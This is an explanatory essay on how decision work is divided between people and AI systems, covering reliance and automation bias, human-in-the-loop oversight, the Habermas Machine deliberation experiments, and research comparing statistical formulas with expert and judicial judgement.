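# Dividing judgement between people and AI: who proposes, who evaluates and who decides

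## What is being divided, and how the result is measured

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to a decision. A radiologist reads a head scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed. A loan officer sees a risk score beside an application. A ministry asks a language model, a program that writes text on request, for a dozen ways to cut traffic deaths, then debates them. There is no agreement on how to divide the work. One popular proposal is for the machine to produce many options and the person to judge them, above all on ethical grounds. A rival view is that whichever judge is more accurate should decide. Another is that a person should have the final say even where the machine is more accurate.

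Comparing these views requires names for the parts of a decision and ways to measure how well a person and a machine perform together.

### The parts of a decision

Many accounts start from Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations make decisions. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, give his four phases as intelligence (finding out what the problem is), design, choice and review. A slightly different list of five is more useful for sharing work with a machine: framing the problem, generating options, evaluating them, choosing one, and answering for the result. Simon's list has no separate phase for evaluation, and it includes reviewing a past choice but not answering for it.

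For example, a hospital committee might have to write rules for allocating intensive-care beds in a bad winter, with an AI system to help it draft them.

The first step, which is easy to overlook, is framing the problem. The committee chooses whether to ask which of tonight's patients gets the last bed or how to need fewer beds. It also chooses whether the rules cover patients who already occupy a bed or only new arrivals. In making these choices, it rules out most of the possible answers before a member types a request into the system.

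Generation means producing candidate options. The system drafts twelve rules, including first come, first served; priority to the patient most likely to survive; priority to the youngest; and a lottery among patients with similar prospects.

Evaluation means judging those drafts against criteria, and ranking, accepting or rejecting them. The criteria might include how many patients would die under each draft and whether it treats patients fairly.

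The committee then votes on which option the hospital adopts. *Final evaluative authority* is the right to decide both the option and the criteria for choosing it. A committee that votes on a ranking whose criteria came with the software has only part of this authority.

Last, when a family asks why their father did not get a bed, a person has to explain and defend the rule, and change it if it was bad. The software can produce an explanation, but it can't be held accountable for the rule.

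The steps overlap. Any list of twelve drafts leaves out others that the system could have produced, so a kind of evaluation has happened before the committee starts reading. A member who notices that every draft works out badly for dialysis patients may also send everyone back to the framing step.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Evaluation involves two jobs that people often do together. In an invented example, 100 patients need a bed, and the system forecasts that 60 would survive under draft A and 55 under draft B. Draft A gets its extra survivors partly by putting patients with long-standing disabilities at the back of the queue. The committee has to judge whether the forecasts are right, which is a factual question, and whether five more survivors justify that queue, which is an ethical one. A member who says only "I don't like A" might doubt the forecast or object to the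 queue, and the two complaints need different replies. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that failing to separate fact from value, or "truth" from "justice", wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes. They were writing about social policy, but the point also fits the committee well.

The separation matters here because the factual question usually has an answer key, a record of right answers that anyone can use to check a judge's work. For example, a hospital can count its deaths at the end of winter. The key may arrive late and be incomplete, since nobody learns whether a patient who was refused a bed would have lived if given one. Still, two forecasters can agree beforehand on what would show one of them to be wrong.

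No count at the end of winter can show whether the disabled patients should have waited. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) explain that an answer key, which researchers call "ground truth", is hard to construct for moral questions because there are several moral frameworks and biases are pervasive. A member who wants the most lives saved and a member who wants every patient to have an equal chance would write different keys, and choosing between them would require answering the same ethical question.

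A common way round this is to use people's verdicts as the answer key and score the system on how often it matches them. That measures agreement, which is worth knowing but is not the same as correctness. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) declines to treat human majorities as moral ground truth, and adds that matching verdicts can rest on different grounds. One member might reject draft A because it breaks a promise the hospital made to its long-term patients, while the system's stated reason for rejecting it is that it is harmful. Their verdicts would count as agreement, but they may disagree on a later draft that breaks the promise without harming anyone.

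The word "usually" is needed for both ethical and factual questions. Some ethical questions have an answer that nearly everyone accepts (no draft may rank patients by skin colour), so people can mark a machine's answers to them much as they would mark arithmetic. Factual evaluation also involves values. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A committee that accepts the 60-survivor forecast on thin data has made a judgement about whom an error would hurt. The two questions are still distinct, but a plan to leave the facts to the machine and the values to people would still leave the machine with some value judgements.

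### Scoring the pair

When the correct answers are known, we can measure how well a person and an AI perform together. Suppose the task is to predict whether a patient will need a ventilator within a day. A doctor alone gets 75% of cases right, the AI alone gets 82%, and the doctor using the AI gets 79%. The doctor is more accurate with the AI's help, but less accurate than the AI alone.

That depends on the comparison. *Augmentation* means that the pair performs better than the person alone. *Complementarity* means that it also performs better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws the same distinction and calls complementarity "human-AI synergy". In the ventilator example, the pair scores four points higher than the doctor alone and three points lower than the AI alone, so it achieves augmentation but not complementarity.

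Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, put the test as a formula. Write L for the error that each party makes on a given set of cases. The pair achieves complementarity on that set when

L(pair) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }

and otherwise it does not. Here the errors are 21% for the pair, 25% for the doctor and 18% for the AI. The smaller of the last two is 18%, and 21% is not below it.

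Each comparison suits a different practical question. The hospital should look for augmentation if it wants to know whether to give its doctors the software, and for complementarity if it wants to know whether to keep a doctor on the task at all. Without complementarity, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, it could use either the doctor or the software alone, whichever performs better. They also accept that augmentation is a sensible target where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation.

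It can be unclear from a paper's wording which comparison is meant. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ask for team accuracy higher than either the human or the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) more plainly requires the combination to beat "both". Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, describe teams that outperform "either humans alone or AI systems alone", and a hurried reader could think 79% meets that standard. A claim that AI "improves decisions" may mean only augmentation.

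Ferrario and colleagues set out several limits of complementarity as a measure. It can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so a doctor at the bedside cannot use it to decide whom to believe. It is relative, so a person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve it by reaching 50% together, although they are still wrong in half of cases. A pair can score well overall and still do badly for one group of patients. The measure also ignores the time and effort the improvement took. For the bed committee, the need for right answers means that a pair can be scored on forecasting deaths under drafts A and B, but not on choosing between the drafts unless somebody first decides which choice is morally right.

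### Taking advice and refusing it

Whether a person and an AI together can outperform the better of the two depends on how much their errors differ and how well the person chooses between their judgements. The ventilator example can also illustrate the terms used to describe that choice.

Suppose that in 100 cases the doctor and the AI are both right in 65, only the AI is right in 17, only the doctor is right in 10, and both are wrong in 8. The doctor is then right in 75 cases and the AI in 82, as before. The doctor answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes this arrangement, with the person as judge and the AI as adviser. Since the question is yes or no, the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's in exactly 27 cases. Here is one way the doctor's final answers could be right in 79 cases.

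| Who is right at first | Cases | Doctor's second answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | stays the same | 65 |
| Only the AI | 17 | switches in 8, stays in 9 | 8 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | stays in 6, switches in 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | stays the same | 0 |

*Appropriate reliance* is following machine advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The doctor rejected good advice in nine cases (under-reliance) and accepted bad advice in four (over-reliance). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a separate measure for each. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong and receive correct advice take it, which the doctor did in 8 of 17 cases (47%). Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right and receive wrong advice keep their answer, which the doctor did in 6 of 10 cases (60%).

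Counting how often people follow the AI does not show whether they follow it when it is right. This doctor switched in 12 of the 27 disagreements. A colleague who also switched 12 times, but only when the AI was right, would finish with 65 + 12 + 10 = 87 correct answers, more than the AI's 82. The two doctors would have relied on the AI equally often, with very different results. Asking people how much they trust the system is not enough either, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

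*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines two kinds of error that result from it in cockpits and control rooms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. The bed committee would make an omission error if the software checked each draft for conflicts with discrimination law but missed one, and the members read no further. It would make a commission error if the software reported six free beds and the committee planned for six, even though the charge nurse's count on the table showed two.

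Skitka's experiment shows how to measure both kinds of error in a laboratory. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and some had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted on another six. Skitka had told the volunteers that the aid could fail but the instruments could not. A group without the aid provided a baseline for missed events, but not for commission errors, which can only happen when there is an aid to follow.

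Legal language can be narrower. The European Union's AI Act describes automation bias as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system (quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). This wording fits commission errors more easily than omission errors.

Over-reliance is the outcome in which a person accepts wrong advice, and automation bias is one possible cause. A doctor who checks everything that can be checked and still accepts a machine's wrong advice has over-relied without being lazy or overly impressed by it.

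The opposite failing is to reject good advice without good reason. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) calls this "automation distrust bias" and traces it either to scepticism about AI in general or to too much faith in prudence, common sense and human expertise. Other authors call it "algorithm aversion". A remedy for one failing can worsen the other, because a reviewer who learns to reject advice more often will also reject more good advice.

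### Where human authority sits

Once the committee has adopted a rule, the hospital may let software apply it to each patient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three places where a person can then hold authority, usually called in the loop, on the loop and over the loop.

A person *in the loop* approves each case. For example, if software proposes a patient for a free hospital bed, nothing happens until a consultant signs. A person *on the loop* monitors the software and intervenes when necessary, so the allocation takes effect unless the duty doctor stops it. A person *over the loop* sets the criteria and reviews the totals. In the hospital, a committee would write the allocation rule and check admissions, refusals and deaths once a month.

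Under both approval and monitoring, a doctor at a screen can block a bed allocation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two differ in kind, because approval is a "gate" and monitoring is a "switch". If the doctor falls asleep, no patient gets a bed under approval, while every allocation goes through under monitoring.

Authority over the loop does not extend to individual allocations. Baum and Laux divide it into periodic review, which happens after the fact and corrects future behaviour, and limits that people set in advance and can later revise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in radiology. A radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients, and retrains the system, is doing systemic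 oversight. Some faults show up only in the totals. For example, a rule may look reasonable in every case but turn away slightly too many patients from one district.

Each position has a drawback. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approving each case gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Monitoring is faster but depends on people staying alert. Reviewing aggregate results works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. Approving every action becomes impossible with AI agents, which plan and carry out long chains of actions.

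A person can also hold a position without using it. A consultant who signs every allocation unread is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no one gets a bed without the signature. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which requires that the system respond to human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person who understood it.

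One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could react, at a sensitivity the driver set beforehand. A hospital could also mix the positions according to what is at stake. The committee would set the criteria and read the monthly figures, the duty doctor could halt any allocation, and a consultant would have to sign off before any patient lost a bed they already occupied.

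## The case for machines that propose and people who judge

The committee writing rules for intensive-care beds had software draft all twelve but kept the vote for itself. Many people would now find that split natural, but the psychologists who first planned how to share work with computers gave people both the drafting and the judging.

### From Fitts's list to the language model

In 1951 ten psychologists advised a United States aviation board on the future of air-traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared what people and machines each do better, and designers of automated systems still start from its list. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from cases to a general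 rule, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

The group used "judgement" in a practical rather than ethical sense, as when a controller facing a new kind of emergency draws on similar experiences and acts sensibly. Improvising included what this section calls generation. A machine of 1951 tried only as many kinds of solution as its designer had planned, while people given a hard problem tried many. So people supplied both the options and the judgement, although the group admitted that it could not foresee what machines engineers might build later.

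Fitts and colleagues also thought people were poor monitors. They wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, and suggested that machines should check people instead of the reverse. A committee comparing twelve drafts has the kind of active task they favoured, unlike a duty doctor who waits all night for a reason to press "stop".

Nine years later, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) imagined a much closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. When he recorded his own working hours, he found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. In one case he spent several hours calculating to make six experiments comparable, then needed a few seconds to see the answer.

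Licklider left hypotheses to people because a computer of his day could follow only the alternatives its programmer had foreseen, and it halted when another turned up. A language model doesn't have this limit. Given a paragraph about intensive-care beds, it returns a dozen drafts that nobody wrote beforehand. Machines could therefore take over generation while people kept the job of evaluation, as Licklider had proposed. He would not have been very surprised, since he thought people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does.

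In *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis set out the current proposal for creative work, in which language models generate alternatives that meet a person's specification, and the person evaluates them, chooses among them and keeps authority over the final decision. The economic reason, according to Nielsen's *AI's Role in Human-AI Symbiosis* (2023), is that it costs less to have the AI produce a range of first ideas and people winnow them. Kim and Luan call the same arrangement "generative expansion" in *Why human-machine teams need deliberate design to be creative* (2026), published by the business school IMD. It is one of three ways of working together that they describe. In the other two, the AI comments on people's ideas, or people and the AI revise each other's.

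Even supporters of the proposal have doubts about who should go first. Gallotta and colleagues also want models to act as "refiners, not generators", producing intermediate material for rounds of criticism. Kim and Luan find that joint creativity tends to stagnate, even over repeated sessions, unless somebody organises the exchange.

### The argument, step by step

The case for the division has four steps, and they don't all rest on the same kind of reason.

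Options have become cheap. A committee that once paid a lawyer for two draft rules can have twelve by lunchtime, or a hundred.

More options should raise the quality of the best one. A little statistics shows by how much. Suppose the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. One draft taken at random is, on average, average. The best of twelve independent drafts lies about 1.63 standard deviations higher, and the best of a hundred about 2.51. But the drafts may resemble one another, and the committee may not recognise the best. Under simple assumptions the expected gain over a single draft is

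gain = r × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

Here m(n) is the figure for n independent drafts (1.63 for twelve), ρ is the correlation in quality between drafts, and r is how closely the judge's ratings match the real differences in quality. A perfect judge has an r of 1, and a judge who guesses has an r of 0.

| Drafts | Correlation between drafts (ρ) | Accuracy of the judge (r) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
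| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 1.63 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

A perfect judge choosing between two independent drafts will, on average, end up with a better one than a mediocre judge choosing among twelve similar drafts. Making drafts easier to generate increases only their number, and each extra draft soon adds little. If the judge is guessing, extra drafts add nothing on average. Experiments are needed to show how similar machine-written ideas are and how well people choose among them.

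Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Licklider likewise spent hours on calculations whose results took seconds to read. Bed rules are harder to check. A member can read a draft in a minute, but a lawyer might need a day to find that it conflicts with discrimination law. No calculation can confirm that a draft is fair, so the claim that checking is easier is weakest for the ethical judgement that the proposal's supporters most want to reserve for people.

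Last, people bear the consequences and can answer for them. A patient loses the bed, and a doctor has to answer to the family. This part of the argument holds even if the doctor isn't good at choosing rules.

That makes it different from the other three, which concern efficiency. If a machine became the better judge as well as the faster drafter, it would be more efficient to let it do both. Gallotta and colleagues base much of their case on competence, arguing that language models can't judge ideas reliably because they learn relations between words without understanding the world the words describe. That may be true, but claims of this kind can become false as machines improve. Fitts's group, for example, also listed pattern recognition and improvisation as human strengths. A supporter who wants the division to last needs the fourth step, or another reason that would still hold if machines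 became more capable.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make their own version of this case. They treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information. When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper coffee raises the demand for sugar. They argue that cheaper prediction likewise makes judgement more valuable, and by judgement they mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth.

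An invented hospital case shows how forecasts and human judgement fit together. One intensive-care bed is free, and software forecasts a 15% chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will need it tonight. Holding the bed unnecessarily delays somebody's operation, while giving it away and then needing it endangers a life. If the second mistake is k times as bad as the first, the hospital should hold the bed whenever the chance is above 1/(1 + k). If k is 9, the threshold is 10% and the hospital holds the bed, but if k is 4, the threshold is 20% and the operation goes ahead. The forecast doesn't determine k. While forecasts were poor, the hospital could follow a fixed habit without ever stating k, but somebody has to state it once a good forecast arrives every evening.

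This explains why judgement matters more, but not who should exercise it. A committee or the company that sells the software could set k once for the whole hospital. The same economists argue in *Power and Prediction* (2022) that separating prediction from judgement can shift decisions to different people. A machine could study the hospital's past choices and predict which k the hospital would pick. There is also a gap between the economists' argument and the proposal, because having a machine write the rule hands over more than prediction. A draft rule already includes a view about how to weigh operations against lives, whereas a forecast of 15% does not.

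OpenAI describes a related division in its own laboratory. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities", which puts people at the framing step. This is one company's account of its own practice, and OpenAI gives no argument that the practice should continue. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so "still" may mean that the company expects this arrangement to change.

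### A working example: the Habermas Machine

The best-documented attempt to have machines propose and people judge is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground among people who disagree. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Part of its appeal is speed. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how American officials, patients and doctors remade the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Practitioners and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

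Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Each group, typically of five, considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members spent five minutes writing their opinions in private. The machine drafted "group statements" from these opinions, and the members rated and ranked them. Each member then wrote a criticism of the winning statement, the machine produced revised statements, and the group ranked those. Finally, the members chose between the first winning statement and the winning revision. The machine produced four statements in each round, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

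The machine contains two language models. The first writes many candidate statements, for example 32. The second, a "reward model", predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's written opinion. The system then combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and passes on the winner, or the top few.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group acting as mediator. These mediators weren't professionals, but they were trained and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The machine had a modest advantage: participants preferred its statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for that.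 Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

A smaller experiment is better evidence about the division of labour. In three sets of groups, members had preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time, but that might only mean that people like what they have just worked on. So 245 new participants wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the criticisms and one that hadn't. They ranked the first version's statements higher, which shows that the criticisms improved the statements.

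Opinions also shifted, and agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on either side, rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and their agreement did not change. Those people never talked to each other, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

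The same team repeated the procedure with a sample of 200 people that matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement rose again. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions, though some of the evidence was marginal. Support for reducing the prison population, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no link between these shifts and any slant in the machine's statements.

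People may not want such a system. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation that AI helps to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey did not examine actual AI statements, so it measures only what people think of the idea.

Political theorists have mostly criticised the goal of consensus. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), his complaint is that Habermas never asked people to organise debate around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues anticipate part of this, writing that a member may endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion without agreeing with all of it. A high endorsement score could therefore mean that members agree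 with the statement or only that they think it fair, and neither shows that the group reached a wise conclusion. The machine doesn't check facts, and its makers accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

Other critics object to how little the people do. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, concludes that the system gives humans a secondary role. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says the rounds of criticism helped people move past their first reactions, but calls the process very controlled, with no direct interaction between participants. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in Communications of the ACM, asks for AI that strengthens the human relationships in democratic debate. The system's makers concede that people who talk privately with a machine miss non-verbal cues and the chance to get to know the other side.

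*Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants' attention limits how far the method can grow, because they must still read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives to deliberate for them. If options keep getting easier to produce and people's attention doesn't grow, any arrangement in which machines propose and people judge will face the same pressure.

### Whoever writes the list

This arrangement assumes that proposing options and evaluating them are separate jobs. The main objection is that proposing already involves judgement, because whoever draws up a list decides what to leave off it and how to describe the rest.

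A committee of three can show how much power that gives. Its members rank three rules for the last bed as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | best chance of survival | lottery | youngest first |
| Beth | lottery | youngest first | best chance of survival |
| Carlos | youngest first | best chance of survival | lottery |

If the drafter leaves out "youngest first", survival beats the lottery by two votes to one. If survival is left out, the lottery beats "youngest first" by the same margin, and if the lottery is left out, "youngest first" beats survival. The members vote freely each time, but the drafter's omission determines the winner. If the drafter includes all three rules, each loses to one of the others, and the committee would at least discover that it has no majority view. Preferences don't always run in a circle like this.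 When one option would beat every other in a one-to-one vote, a drafter can stop it under majority rule only by leaving it out, which is easy to do.

The wording of a proposal also affects how people judge it. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% of participants chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain, but only 22% chose it when the outcomes were described as deaths. A drafter who writes "60 of 100 patients survive" therefore nudges the committee, intentionally or not.

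A language model can have this effect without having an agenda. Gallotta and colleagues say that training on human feedback pushes models towards preferred, conventional answers. If that is right, a model's drafts already reflect the preferences of earlier raters.

The Habermas Machine is a clear example of the problem. If the first model writes 32 candidates and the group ranks four, the group never reads the other 28. The reward model and the simulated election chose the four. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that this selection step was most responsible for the statements that groups endorsed highly, according to the follow-up by Tessler and colleagues. So the machine contributed most by evaluating the candidates, which it did by predicting what the people would think, before the people judged the remaining ones.

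Judging can also involve proposing. A participant who writes "say something about cost" is judging one statement and helping to write the next. Licklider expected this overlap. He wrote that if a person and a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do, nobody will be able to separate their contributions neatly. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a related criticism of Fitts's list in 2002, arguing that giving a task to a machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses. A committee that has stopped drafting may become worse at noticing what a draft lacks, much as Fitts and colleagues feared that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose their flying skills.

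Supporters can reply that people frame the problem and set the criteria first. If the bed committee has already written that no rule may put disabled patients last, it can reject a list in which every draft does. This protects against bad options but does less about good ones that never appear, because a list can meet every criterion and still omit the rule the committee would have liked best. People also discover what they care about by looking at options; the member who noticed the harm to dialysis patients had to read the drafts first. People therefore need to revisit the criteria after seeing the drafts, when the drafts have already influenced them.

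It also matters who sets the questions and the goal. In the British experiments, a language model suggested the questions and the researchers vetted them. The researchers also decided that the machine should aim for endorsement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the same machine could be instructed to bring out areas of disagreement instead. The participants ranked four statements, but this gave them no say in the machine's goal.

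A second reply is to have several sources propose. The committee could ask two different models, the nurses' union and a patients' group to list options without seeing each other's lists. An option is then lost only if all four miss it. This helps a lot when the sources have different blind spots, but little when they share them, as two models trained on similar text may. The Habermas Machine does this in part, because it works from the members' own opinions. On a scale the researchers built to measure agreement with each question, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of opinions in the group. That limits how far the machine can pull a group towards a position none of its members holds, but it also means the machine would seldom introduce them to such a position.

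Using more sources can also bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Four lists of twelve make 48 drafts, and a tired committee will want somebody to cut them to six. If the committee gives that job to software, the software is again judging which drafts people should consider.

At that point it may be sensible to make the selection visible. The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues treats the rule for combining rankings as something designers can inspect and adjust, for instance to give a minority more weight. That is an advantage over a single chatbot that writes six options and gives no sign of what it passed over. But the rule covers only how votes are counted, and the votes are a model's guesses about what people would want. A member who wants to know why a draft disappeared would have to question those guesses as well as the count. A hospital could let the committee read a few rejected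 drafts chosen at random and put any of them back on the list, though this would take members another hour, and the machine was supposed to save them time.

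## The case for letting the more accurate judge decide

Some psychologists, economists and lawyers think the authority to judge should go to whichever person or machine has the better record. Researchers have been comparing the records of people and machines on many questions of fact since the 1950s.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the argument in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of using the information in a file on a patient, student or prisoner. An expert can read the file and form an opinion, or somebody can turn the information into numbers and combine them with a fixed formula. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

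William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between experts and formulas with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula in a hospital or court because it is cheaper to run. Formulas kept their advantage even over more experienced experts.

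An algorithm's lead over people can be small. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an earlier experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, was right 65% of the time. After each answer, the participants learned whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. When the paper repeated the experiment without that feedback, the algorithms' lead was larger.

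Even a very crude formula can predict more accurately than people. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students after a few years. He used three facts from each application: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38, and one that gave the three facts equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, all of whom it had admitted, so its ratings had less room to vary than they would have among all applicants.

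Equal weights work because the facts are all related to the outcome in the same direction. Better grades and better test scores both suggest a better student, so moderate changes to the weights barely change the ranking. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, they need 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula before they do better than equal weights.

Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found into an overall judgement. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' coded features did. Here people choose what to consider and a formula weighs it, which is nearly the reverse of having machines propose and people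 judge.

### Why consistency counts for so much

Dawes also described replacing an expert with a formula built to predict that expert's judgements. These formulas usually predict the real outcome better than the experts they are modelled on. In one study of 29 clinical psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist for 26 of the 29.

The "lens model" of the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, in the form Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, shows how this can happen. It measures accuracy as a correlation:

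accuracy of the judge = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is how well the best weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts the outcome. S is the judge's consistency, measured by how closely the judge's ratings follow a weighted sum of those facts. G is how well the judge's weighted sum matches the best one. C covers what the weighted sums leave out, and is positive when the judge's departures from his or her usual weights tend to be right.

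Suppose E is 0.5, G is 0.9, S is 0.7 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is then about 0.32. A formula that copies the judge's weights and applies them identically every time scores G × E, or 0.45, without using any extra information. A formula with ideal weights scores 0.50, so in this example the judge loses far more accuracy through inconsistency than through having the wrong weights.

But if C were 0.4 instead of zero, the judge would score 0.56 and beat both formulas. The case for the formula therefore depends on whether people's departures from their own habits reflect knowledge or are just noise.

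### Judges, bail and the missing outcomes

Bail is a good example because the decision depends on a prediction. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and in some places the judge must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, such as missing a hearing or committing a new crime.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases. Their simulation suggested that it could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. These figures are forecasts, since no court had let the algorithm decide.

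Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If judges jail people for good reasons that the records omit, an algorithm that releases those people will seem to perform better than it would in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases almost at random. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and let the algorithm jail the riskiest until it was as strict as a stricter judge. The algorithm still did better than that judge. However, the largest forecast gains also rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved.

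That research compared an algorithm with judges who didn't have it, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's advice and could overrule it. Their data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have jailed.

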